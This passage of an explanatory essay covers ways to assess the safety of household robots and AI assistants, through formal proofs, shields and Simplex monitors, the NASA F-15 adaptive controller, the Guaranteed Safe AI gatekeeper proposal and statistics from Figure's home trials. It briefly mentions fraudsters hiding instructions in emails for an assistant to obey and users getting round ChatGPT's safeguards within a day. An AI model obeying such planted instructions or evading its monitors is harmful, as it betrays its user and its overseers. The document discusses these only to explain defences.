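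It is also possible to show that a modest number is enough. A run chosen at random covers any given pair with probability 1/25, so at every stage there is some run that covers at least a twenty-fifth of the pairs still left. After n runs chosen this way, the number of uncovered pairs is at most

4,750 × (24/25)ⁿ

which drops below one at n = 208. So 208 runs will always do, and a good plan may need far fewer. By the same argument, 1,478 runs cover every combination of three values. A laboratory with one mock flat could manage either.

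This arithmetic depends on the list of features. Suppose the grandfather comes home from hospital with an oxygen machine and ten metres of clear tube across the carpet. If tubing isn't one of the twenty features, the robot can pass all 208 runs without encountering any, then coil up the tube and put it in a drawer. Adding tubing as a twenty-first feature would raise the upper bound only from 208 runs to 210, but someone has to think of adding it. Testing in real homes, as Figure did in 30, includes features that nobody listed, but only the ones found in those homes.

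### Modelling what nobody can list

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists environment modelling as one of five challenges in proving properties of AI systems. In areas where verification has traditionally succeeded, such as device drivers, engineers know exactly where the system ends and its environment begins. They don't need to know what the operating system will do next, because they can model it as able to do anything at any moment, within a few stated constraints. Such a model usually includes behaviour that never happens, but this is harmless because a proof that holds for all the modelled behaviour also holds for the behaviour that really occurs.

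Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter for a car in rush-hour traffic. A model of the environment that permits too much also produces too many false alarms. For a home robot, a model that permits anything would allow a child to appear from nowhere ten centimetres from the robot's moving arm. The verifier would correctly report that no controller can avoid the child, but the engineers would learn nothing from the report. To prevent such reports, they have to specify what can't happen in a home, which is as hard as listing everything that can happen.

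Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers work backwards from the property P, looking for assumptions A such that M satisfies P in every environment where A holds. They choose an A that the system can check efficiently while it runs. For a robot that must not hit anyone, A might include "nobody within two metres is moving faster than a walk". If the check fails, the robot stops and can report the reason to its owner. Ideally, A would restrict the environment as little as possible, but the engineers may have to accept a stricter version that is easier to check or explain. In 2017 the method worked only in simple cases.

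This seems the most promising approach for physical safety, since nobody has to describe the whole flat. It helps less with the heart tablets, because the robot would need to check that nothing it is about to throw away is medicine, and the tablets are in danger precisely because it can't reliably tell that from its cameras.

Russell and colleagues suggest that perhaps the most salient difference from ordinary software is that a robot's designers know its environment at best in part, whereas the correctness of ordinary software is defined relative to a fixed and known machine. They suggest that it may be practical to verify instead that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. Such a proof would rule out some planning faults, but not errors caused by mistaken knowledge, such as a robot putting tablets in the bin because it mistook them for sweets.

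### What surrounds an assistant

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) describes open environments as lacking clear boundaries, changing over time (sometimes abruptly), and possibly including adversaries. This description fits the assistant's environment even better than the robot's, because the walls of the flat limit where the robot operates.

The assistant's environment includes its user's accounts, which can change overnight, as when a bank adds a confirmation step. It also includes other software, such as a shared calendar or a supplier's assistant that answers emails, and messages from anyone who has the user's address. A sender may be a fraudster whose invoice looks like the plumber's, or who hides an instruction in an email for the assistant to read and obey. The counting exercise is impossible here because free text isn't limited to five values.

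A narrow domain is easier to enforce for the assistant than for the robot, because everything reaches the assistant through software connections that the company can control. The company could limit automatic payments to bills under $200 and to account numbers that the user has paid before. The landlord's new account would then fall outside the domain, and the assistant would have to ask. A program can check both conditions exactly. It can't check whether a bill is genuine, but a fraudster gains little from a fake invoice if the money can go only to the real plumber.

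### When only the surroundings change

A written domain can also go out of date without any change to the system. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, uses a machine-learning model to predict whether each item will be on a shop's shelves. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that from mid-March 2020 the accuracy of the metric the company used to evaluate these predictions fell from 93% to 61%. It fell because customers who normally bought toilet paper now and then had begun to clear the shelves of it, while the model was using weeks of data about how people used to shop.

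The engineers retrained the model on at most ten days of data and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. Instacart's own account, *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, reports that the training window shrank from 30 days to a week or even three days. By June, accuracy was back to about 85%. Shorter windows made the predictions reflect more recent conditions but left the model less data to learn from.

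In Wing's notation, the model M and the property P stayed the same but the environment E changed, so freezing the model would not have helped. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) found that early methods for assessing AI assume that the data will never change. Other methods require a precise description of the environment and a new assessment after any change to it. For shops in March 2020, that could have meant a new assessment every day. Households change less dramatically, but a new baby or a Christmas tree could also invalidate a result.

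### Inputs that the system helped to make

The pandemic came from outside, but a system also changes its own surroundings. Let e(t) be the state of the surroundings at step t, a(t) the system's action and u(t) everything that other people and things do. Then

e(t+1) = f(e(t), a(t), u(t))

and the system's next input is whatever it can observe of e(t+1). Some of tomorrow's inputs are therefore results of today's actions. An assessor who replays recorded inputs won't see this effect, because a recording continues in the same way whatever the system does.

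A feedback loop could form in Instacart's model, which relies on shoppers' reports of which items they found to predict what is in stock. When the model gave an item a low chance of being in stock, the company could remove it from search results, as happened with baking yeast in early April 2020. But if customers can't order yeast, no shopper looks for it or reports that it is back on the shelf. Unless the company has other data, the model could keep predicting a shortage after it has ended.

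A similar loop could hide the assistant's mistakes. If it wrongly files a bill as junk, and then does the same with the reminders, a search of the inbox will turn up no unpaid bill. The robot's owner may also change their habits. Someone who used to pick up the scissors may start leaving them on the floor for the robot to deal with, which makes the room more dangerous for the robot to work in than before.

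### Signs that the system has left its domain

The clearest sign is a failed check on a written condition, such as when an account number is unfamiliar. Other signs are indirect. The robot's map of the flat may stop matching what its cameras show, the robot may need remote help more often, or the owner may keep undoing its work.

Worsening results are also a sign, though a late one. Instacart found that the share of orders cancelled because items were out of stock rose sharply at the start of the pandemic, and again on a smaller scale during floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula. A company with thousands of orders a day can see such a rise quickly, but a household with one robot can't. If the robot's success rate fell from 93% to 85%, the owner would expect about six failures in a month of 40 jobs instead of three. But a robot still succeeding 93% of the time would have six or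 more failures in about one month in seventeen.

Some departures from the permitted environment don't show up in the system's own records. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger describes a Waymo car speeding up among construction signs and flashing lights in May. If the software doesn't recognise a construction zone, its logs will show an ordinary drive, so an assessor has to compare them with a record that the system didn't produce. For cars, this can be the road agency's schedule of closures, and Waymo's summer fixes included better use of advance information about planned works. The assistant's company can compare the assistant's payment log with the bank statement. For a robot, there may be no such record unless the owner inspects the flat.

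## Proving safety when behaviour is computed after delivery

Once an assessor has a requirement P and a description of the environment E, the remaining term in E, M ⊨ P is M, the system itself. Engineers can prove a great deal about some systems. In *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved that cars under adaptive cruise control never collide, however many cars and lanes there are, even while cars join, leave and change lanes. Their proof depends on things that the designers of a cruise control know before delivery and the makers of a tidying robot don't.

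### Why the cars do not collide

The proof starts with two cars on a straight lane. The follower has position x and speed v, and the leader has position y and speed w. No car can accelerate faster than A, and every car's emergency brakes slow it at a rate of at least b and at most B. A car may take up to ε seconds to react, because sensors and controllers need time.

Within these limits, the leader can accelerate, coast or brake at any moment. The follower may always brake at b or harder, and once it has stopped it may stay where it is. It may do anything else only if it is far enough behind. Leaving reaction time aside, this means

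x + v²/2b < y + w²/2B

A car braking at a steady rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before stopping. The left side is therefore where the follower would stop with the weakest brakes, and the right side is where the leader would stop with the strongest.

Suppose the follower is doing 30 m/s and the leader 25 m/s, on a road where brakes range from 4 to 8 m/s². The gap has to be more than

30²/(2 × 4) − 25²/(2 × 8) = 112.5 − 39.1 = 73.4 metres

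If the engineers knew that every car braked at exactly 8 m/s², a gap of about 17 metres would be enough. Most of the required gap allows for uncertainty about how well the cars brake.

The follower may also be accelerating when the leader brakes, and may not notice for ε seconds. To allow for this, the gap has to grow by

(A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The second bracket is the distance the follower covers while it accelerates at A for the whole delay. Multiplying that distance by A/b gives the extra room it needs to stop from its higher speed. If A is 2 m/s² and the delay is half a second, the formula adds 22.9 metres, so the total is about 96 metres.

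Nobody could check every possible journey, so the proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no permitted action can break. Here, the follower's stopping place must lie behind the leader's. While the follower brakes with acceleration a, its stopping place moves at the rate v(1 + a/b), which is never positive because a is −b or lower. The leader's stopping place moves at w(1 + a/B), where a is now the leader's acceleration. This is never negative because the leader can't brake harder than B. The stopping places therefore stay in order. When the follower isn't braking, the extra distance for the delay keeps them in order until the follower can react again. The cars can't touch while the invariant holds. If they were at the same position, the inequality would make the leader faster, so it would be pulling away from the follower.

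Loos and colleagues proved the two-car case with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They then extended the result to a queue of any length, in which each car needs to know only about the car directly ahead. Every car can stop whatever the cars ahead do, so small reaction delays don't add up along the queue and cause a crash, as they can in some designs. A car may enter a lane only where it leaves a safe gap in front and behind. The proof is modular, so if a manufacturer changes the controller, its engineers have to redo only the two-car proof.

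In the model, lanes are straight, sensor readings are accurate and arrive within ε, and acceleration takes effect as soon as the controller sets it. Loos and colleagues left curves and sensor errors to future work. If a dirty sensor measures a 60-metre gap as 100 metres, the theorem is still true but doesn't guarantee that car's safety.

### What a robot maker does not know

| What the proof needs | Cruise control | A robot told to tidy up |
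|---|---|---|
| A fixed requirement | Cars never touch | Depends on this owner, including limits the owner hasn't mentioned |
| A small model of the surroundings | Positions, speeds and four constants | Furniture, people, pets, tablets and whatever else is on the floor |
| A known rule for acting | The follower's permitted actions | A plan that the software computes after the request |

The last row matters most to Srivastava and Fainekos, whose examples of planning code include DQN, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An engineer could prove that DQN updates its estimates as designed and still not know whether the robot will throw away somebody's heart tablets.

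The problem in this row is less serious than it looks, though. The rule for the follower only limits its acceleration, so the proof covers any software that obeys the limit, including software that nobody has written yet. This works as long as the designer can write down a limit that makes every permitted action harmless. One inequality is enough for collisions, but a limit for "tidy up" would have to cover specific objects such as the jigsaw.

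Engineers can also prove something about the planning code itself. Let g be any goal and m any model of the room. For many planners it is possible to prove that

for every g and m, any plan the planner returns achieves g in m

This covers every task at once and is a useful guarantee against programming errors. But it shows only that the robot acts correctly given the information it has, so it offers no protection if the software has mistranslated the request (a wrong g) or misperceived the room (a wrong m).

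### What engineers can prove for every task

The simplest guarantees are limits on speed and force, which the motor electronics can enforce by rejecting any command above them. These limits reduce the damage from a collision but don't prevent one. At its listed walking speed, NEO has roughly 29 joules of kinetic energy, and halving the speed would reduce that to about 7.

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces any action proposed by a robot's planner that would break a fixed safety rule. Let R be the set of situations from which the robot could still obey the rule by falling back on some simple action, such as stopping. Each time the planner proposes an action, the shield works out every situation the action could lead to before the next check. If all of them are in R, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback. If the robot starts in R and the fallback keeps it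 there, it never leaves R, whatever the planner proposes. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a neural network that nobody understands.

For a wheeled robot approaching a sofa, R follows from the cruise control formula with the leader's speed set to zero. If the robot travels at 1.4 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², it has to start braking at least 49 centimetres away, plus an allowance for reaction time. According to *Case Study*, a web page about the cruise control proof, Platzer and three colleagues published a formal verification of obstacle avoidance for ground robots in 2017, so this part of the method carries over. It is harder to apply to a humanoid, which may fall over if it stops suddenly mid-step.

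A Simplex arrangement replaces the whole controller rather than a single action. A complex controller runs the system until a monitor detects that the system is close to the edge of the region where a simple, verified controller could still keep it safe. The monitor then switches control to the simple one. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switch. For a tidying robot, the simple controller might make the robot set down whatever it is holding, stand still and ask for help.

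The table compares the methods on harms that a tidying robot could cause.

| Possible harm | Speed and force limits | Shield | Simplex backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm hits a toddler | Softer blow | Stops the arm in time, if the sensors detect the toddler | Takes over if the main controller is behaving erratically |
| The planning software crashes in mid-step | No help | Can stop the robot, if stopping is safe | Brings the robot to a stable stance |
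| Water reaches a power socket | No help | Prevents it at any socket the robot recognises | No help |
| Heart tablets go in the bin | No help | Prevents it if the robot recognises the tablets | No help |
| The half-finished jigsaw goes back in its box | No help | No help unless the owner has mentioned it | No help |

The methods work best at the top of the table, where the harm is physical and the same in every home. Further down, a shield depends on the robot recognising objects, and the proof covers the shield's logic but not the recognition. In the last row, the owner loses three evenings' work even though everything functions as designed.

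A shield suits the bill-paying assistant's $200 limit on automatic payments better. An engineer could prove that no larger automatic payment leaves the account, whatever language model the assistant uses. The engineer still has to choose the rule carefully. A limit of $200 per payment permits fifty payments of $199, so the shield should also limit the monthly total. Neither limit will stop the assistant from paying a $90 bill that the user is disputing.

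Shields also can't make a system complete its task. If the owner's instruction is written as F(room_tidy) ∧ G(¬desk_disturbed), a shield can enforce the second part by blocking any action that would disturb the desk. It can't enforce the first part, because a robot can fail to tidy the room without taking any action the shield would block, for example by standing in the hall all day, which satisfies every rule in this section.

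Doing nothing isn't always safe. An assistant that freezes whenever it is unsure may miss a rent payment, and a robot that freezes while handing someone a pan of hot soup could burn them. Handing over to a person can also introduce failures, as Topcu and colleagues point out, because the system and its operator have to coordinate. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each kind of situation, which for a home robot requires some knowledge of the task.

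### A flight controller that learned in the air

An aircraft controller that keeps learning but never changes its task is an easier case, and NASA has flight-tested one. The F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to keep a heavily modified fighter flyable after damage. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe its design in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. When the pilot moved the stick, a reference model computed how a healthy aircraft should respond. A conventional controller set the control surfaces to produce that response and corrected the remaining errors. A small neural network then added its own correction, a weighted sum of signals from the aircraft and its controls, and adjusted the weights while the errors stayed large.

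The designers proved that the tracking error (the difference between the actual and the desired response) and the network's weights would stay bounded. They didn't know what damage the aircraft might suffer or what weights the network would learn, but knowing the objective, which was to match the reference model, was enough for the proof. They used Lyapunov's method, which involves finding a quantity, similar to energy, that falls whenever the errors or weights become too large.

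A bounded error can still be large, so the engineers set fixed limits on the network's weights. They also added dead zones, which stopped it from adapting to errors smaller than 120% of those seen in simulations of the undamaged aircraft. Without the dead zones, the network might have kept adjusting to trivial errors.

The network ran on a single processor with no backup, and a fault there could have moved a control surface to its limit. Monitors on the main flight computers could therefore switch the network off and return to the conventional control laws, which is essentially a Simplex arrangement. The first version of the monitors switched the network off when the aircraft left a set range of speeds, angles and accelerations. In a simulation of a runaway pitch command, they did so at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. The monitors had worked as designed, but their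 designers had left no margin for the aircraft's continued motion after the switch. The ε terms in the cruise control proof provide such a margin.

The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which kept the network's command inside a slowly moving window. Brief, fast commands got through, but a command that kept pushing one way soon reached the edge of the window. The limiter then held it there and stopped the network from learning. If the command kept pushing for a tenth to a quarter of a second, depending on the axis, the conventional controller took over. In the same simulation, the aircraft now peaked at about 2.3 g.

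In flights that began in early 2006, NASA simulated damage by freezing the left stabilator, one of the tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pilots then had to hold position beside another aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that adaptation generally improved the pitch response but also produced a tendency toward roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections made the rolling worse. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, report that pilots gave the damaged aircraft an average rating of 4 without adaptation and 5 with it, on a scale where higher is worse. They caution that there were too few ratings to be definitive.

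The dead zone, one of the safeguards, contributed to the oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to a single weight, which fed roll signals into the pitch correction. Another weight could have cancelled the effect, but the network never adjusted it because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. Simply shrinking the dead zone isn't the remedy, because the network would then react to errors it should ignore.

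Burken and colleagues found a second fault in the design. One of the network's inputs came from the conventional controller's error correction, which was computed from the same errors that drove the learning. The weight on this input therefore tended to grow in one direction, which made the controller respond more strongly. Combined with a delay of four or five computing steps, the stronger response caused oscillations, which produced more errors and made the weight grow further. The team removed the input, simplified the dead zones and slowed the learning. In later flights with control surface failures, the new version did significantly better than both the old network and no adaptation.

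The same kind of boundedness proof applied to the old design and the new one. It ruled out errors that grow without limit, but not the oscillations, which are bounded and still very unpleasant for a pilot. The proof was correct but established a weaker property than the one the pilots cared about, and only flight tests showed the difference.

The pilots were learning too. With the stabilator frozen and no adaptation, one pilot rated getting into position a 6 and holding it a 5. On a later flight, the same pilot gave both tasks a 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that practice had taught the pilots to move the stick diagonally without noticing, and that this could have affected what the network learned. An owner who starts phrasing requests differently because the robot keeps misunderstanding them could similarly affect what the robot learns.

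In other flights, NASA made the aircraft artificially less stable. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports that adaptation improved the stability margins, but that the network's weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring. The monitors seem to have worked as intended, since Bosworth notes in a summary of the programme that they switched the network off only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

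For a robot or an assistant, the most useful part of this design is that it keeps the safety mechanisms separate from the part that learns. The network could change its weights within its limits, but it couldn't change the monitors or the control laws they switched back to. A household shield needs the same protection. If it relies on a vision model to find toddlers, and an update or the robot's own learning changes that model, the proof of the shield's logic still holds, but the shield may get worse inputs than before.

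### Proving a plan after the system has made it

None of this establishes that the system will do the right thing with a particular request. But once the robot has planned how to tidy the room, a program could try to prove that the plan is safe before the robot carries it out.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of guarantee to AI in general. Their approach needs three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system or its output meets the specification in the world model. In Wing's notation, the world model is E and the specification is P. Wing and Seshia are among the paper's 17 authors.

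The guarantee can be a proof that nothing can go wrong, but it can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computing time. How developers built the AI system and whether anybody can interpret it don't matter, as long as the verifier can check what it produces.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence when the stakes are high. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. A driverless car's test record can also go out of date, because human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. They compare today's AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

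The cruise control model fits on one page, but the household robot example shows how much work the idea still needs. Its specification requires the robot to do diverse chores, adapt to people's needs and ensure that no harm comes to humans, while its world model covers "various layouts of homes and diverse tasks". Somebody would still have to work out the details of both.

#### Is the world too complicated to model?

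Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this objection themselves. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − q)ⁿ

For long tasks, the formula gives a strong guarantee only if the model is very rarely wrong. If tidying a room takes 1,000 steps and the model is wrong once in 1,000 steps, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of only about 37%. To guarantee 99.9%, the error rate has to be about one in a million per step, and someone needs evidence that the model achieves that rate in this particular flat.

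Another reply is that an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument is somewhat persuasive for very capable systems, although people may not be able to inspect a model inside a neural network. It is much less persuasive for household accidents, because a robot can throw away a box of tablets without a deep understanding of the world.

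They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right and is a good reason to write them down, but a model can still leave out the oxygen tube on the carpet, which a test in that living room would include.

To account for people's behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a range of actions and proving that the system is safe for all of them, as engineers already do for operating systems. The cruise control proof treats the lead car this way. This works for cars because brakes and engines limit what a driver can make a car do within half a second. A toddler's range of actions is much wider, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

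#### Can anyone write the specification?

"Harm" has no agreed definition, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that a requirement for a whole system can be easier to write than requirements for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision precisely without defining what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian. AI systems could also help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

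The last suggestion could be useful in a home, where an assistant with two readings of "old files" could show the user a photograph that it would delete under only one of them. Still, the paper defines the specification as encoding a society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after public deliberation. Such criteria can limit how often home robots may break someone's wrist, but they can't settle whether the jigsaw matters, because only the owner can say.

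Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend starting with narrow problems, such as machines that provably refuse a login without the right credentials, or DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. These seem much more achievable because the designers know the objective before delivery and the rule doesn't change from one user to the next.

#### Who will do the proving?

Proofs about even fairly simple software have required a lot of expert labour. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work, and this part of their case has held up best. The proof may be far too long for anyone to read, but a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm it, so people need to trust only the checker, the specification and the world model.

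### Where guaranteed safety stands in 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety by design as a research area, but describes world models with formal guarantees as still hard to build. The main attempt to build the whole approach has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should interact with the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

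In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition for £18 million to fund a team that would develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. It decided to spend more on tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the abilities the team was meant to develop.

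Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The plan gives priority to cybersecurity, with later extensions to energy, transport and medical devices. Possible applications include systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, where the proof covers all three together. "Robotics in human environments" appears in a long list of examples at the end. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

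An earlier American defence programme set a good precedent in cybersecurity by using formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, in real vehicles such as a helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, by December 2026 the agency was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each finished system.

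This is less ambitious than a gatekeeper for all powerful AI, but probably sensible, because the new projects are much more like cruise control than tidying. Their designers can state the threats and the required properties before anyone uses the software. This narrower aim also makes the assistant a better candidate than the robot. A company could build a verified payment gate that enforces the user's limits no matter how the language model behind it changes, though the user would still have to tell the gate which bills are in dispute. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

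## Testing before release

An engineer can prove that a shield works, but not that a robot will recognise heart tablets or make an unfamiliar bed properly, so those abilities have to be tested in trials. The results are easiest to interpret for a frozen system, because every trial is run on the same system that customers will receive.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a robot fails at a task with probability p, and the outcome of one trial has no effect on another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

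(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who has seen n clean trials wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or in logarithms

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about

3/n

If a robot completes 100 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 task in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten minutes a task, those trials would take one robot nearly seven months, running day and night.

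The 95% figure describes the test method, not this particular robot. A robot whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a one in twenty chance of producing the clean record. If a company tested twenty designs that were all slightly worse than the limit, it could expect about one to pass.

A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. The engineers will probably want to fix the fault, but that changes the robot, so the earlier trials no longer strictly count.

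Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how serious the failure is and how many robots the company sells. An owner who sets three tasks a day would see about one failure every nine years, but a company with 10,000 such customers would have about three failures a day. That is acceptable if the robots fold towels crookedly, but not if they lose heart tablets.

### Failure rates too low to test

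In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli showed that very high reliability takes impractically long to test. They considered a system that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails about once in ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

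Engineers can extrapolate from earlier fixes to estimate how many fixes a program needs, but finding those bugs by testing can take too long. They test the program until it fails, fix the bug, and repeat, then extend the trend in the failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

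Redundancy could make a system more reliable, but showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing the same failure rate for a single program. Suppose three teams write the program separately and the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. However, in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Joint failures are also a concern if an assistant's maker has a second language model check every payment. Both models may have learned from similar text, so an invoice that fools one could well fool the other.

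Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Nobody will demand one failure in a billion from a robot that folds towels, but preventing some household harms takes more than modest reliability. To show that its robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million tasks, a company needs about three million tasks with no such injury. That would take a hundred robots nearly seven months, and people would have to reset the room each time. This is a good reason to build speed limits and shields, since testers don't have to test for failures that engineers have already proved impossible.

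The bill-paying assistant is easier to test. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and take little time to test. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, sixteen days of testing are enough even for their one-in-a-billion requirement. A language model takes much longer than a tenth of a second to go through an inbox, but its maker can run thousands of simulated inboxes at once. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the test. The maker can avoid that work by using simulated bills whose correct handling it already knows, but the result then covers only the kinds of bill it thought of.

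All these calculations assume that p stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that if p changes with time, engineers have to measure it separately for each moment of interest, which requires even more testing.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Household robots still fail much more often than this. In September 2026, Figure published the results of its trials in 30 homes. The results are unusually informative because the company set itself strict rules. The robots ran a model called Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Figure had rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) gives the scoring rules, which Figure set before the trials began.

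| Task | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Fold towels | The four corners of each towel within an inch of one another | Three minutes per towel |
| Make the bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

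Figure gave no partial credit, so a robot that put away 14 of 15 toys failed. A robot also failed if a person had to step in for safety. For each task, Figure used the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained model) in all 30 homes, and it chose that checkpoint without using the trial results. An AI model and human reviewers confirmed that none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the training data for these tasks. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, adds that each trial had its own starting arrangement and that Figure reset the rooms the same way for every model it compared.

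*Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56.4%. The model without pretraining on human behaviour had a success rate of 9%. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, and since Figure kept everything else the same, the pretraining very probably caused it.

Smaller improvements would be much harder to detect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each model. By the same method, distinguishing 56% from 60% would take about 2,400. If Figure's next model scored 60% in another 420 trials, nobody could therefore be confident that it was better.

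### How precise is 56%?

If the 420 trials were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be

0.564 ± 1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420) = 0.564 ± 0.047

or about 52% to 61%. But trials in the same home probably resemble one another. A narrow gap between the bed and the wall makes every attempt at that bed harder, so the tenth attempt there adds less information than a first attempt somewhere else.

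Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per home and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same home. The correlation is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home ends the same way. Sharing 420 trials evenly among 30 homes gives m = 14. The values of ρ below are illustrative and don't come from Figure's data.

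| Assumed ρ | Variance multiplied by | Equivalent number of independent trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 420 | 52% to 61% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 183 | 49% to 64% |
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 86 | 46% to 67% |
| 1 | 14 | 30 | 39% to 74% |

The last row is too pessimistic. If every trial in a home ended the same way, about 13 of the homes would have had no successes, but 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports Figure's statement that the robots succeeded at least once in every home. Still, the interval includes 50% even with a correlation of 0.1, so it isn't certain that the robots would succeed more than half the time in homes like these.

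Repeated trials in the same homes don't help test a robot against rare features of homes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly argues that evidence that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of runs. Suppose Figure had picked its 30 homes at random and none of them had an oxygen tube across the carpet. By the 3/n rule, up to about a tenth of all homes could still have one.

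Figure didn't choose the homes at random, since they were rented homes in one part of California. 爱范儿's article suggests that they may have lacked everyday mess, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable down the side of the sofa. In the demonstration video that 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes, staff scattered the objects on purpose and a person handed the robot the basket. The intervals in the table don't account for the difference between such a home and one where a family lives.

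### What the trials did not measure

The trials measured whether the robots achieved the goal g, but measured whether they kept within the limits k only where somebody had to intervene. Under the published rules, a robot that ran out of time counts as one failure, the same as a robot that somebody stopped from pulling over a lamp. A robot that chipped a vase while putting away the last toy could count as a success if nobody stepped in. An assessor would want a separate count of everything the robots damaged or nearly damaged.

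Even if none of the 420 trials had caused any harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm would be about 3/420, or one task in 140. At that rate, an owner who sets three tasks a day would see a harmful incident about every seven weeks. The number of trials is reasonable for estimating a success rate near one half but far too small to show that harm is rare.

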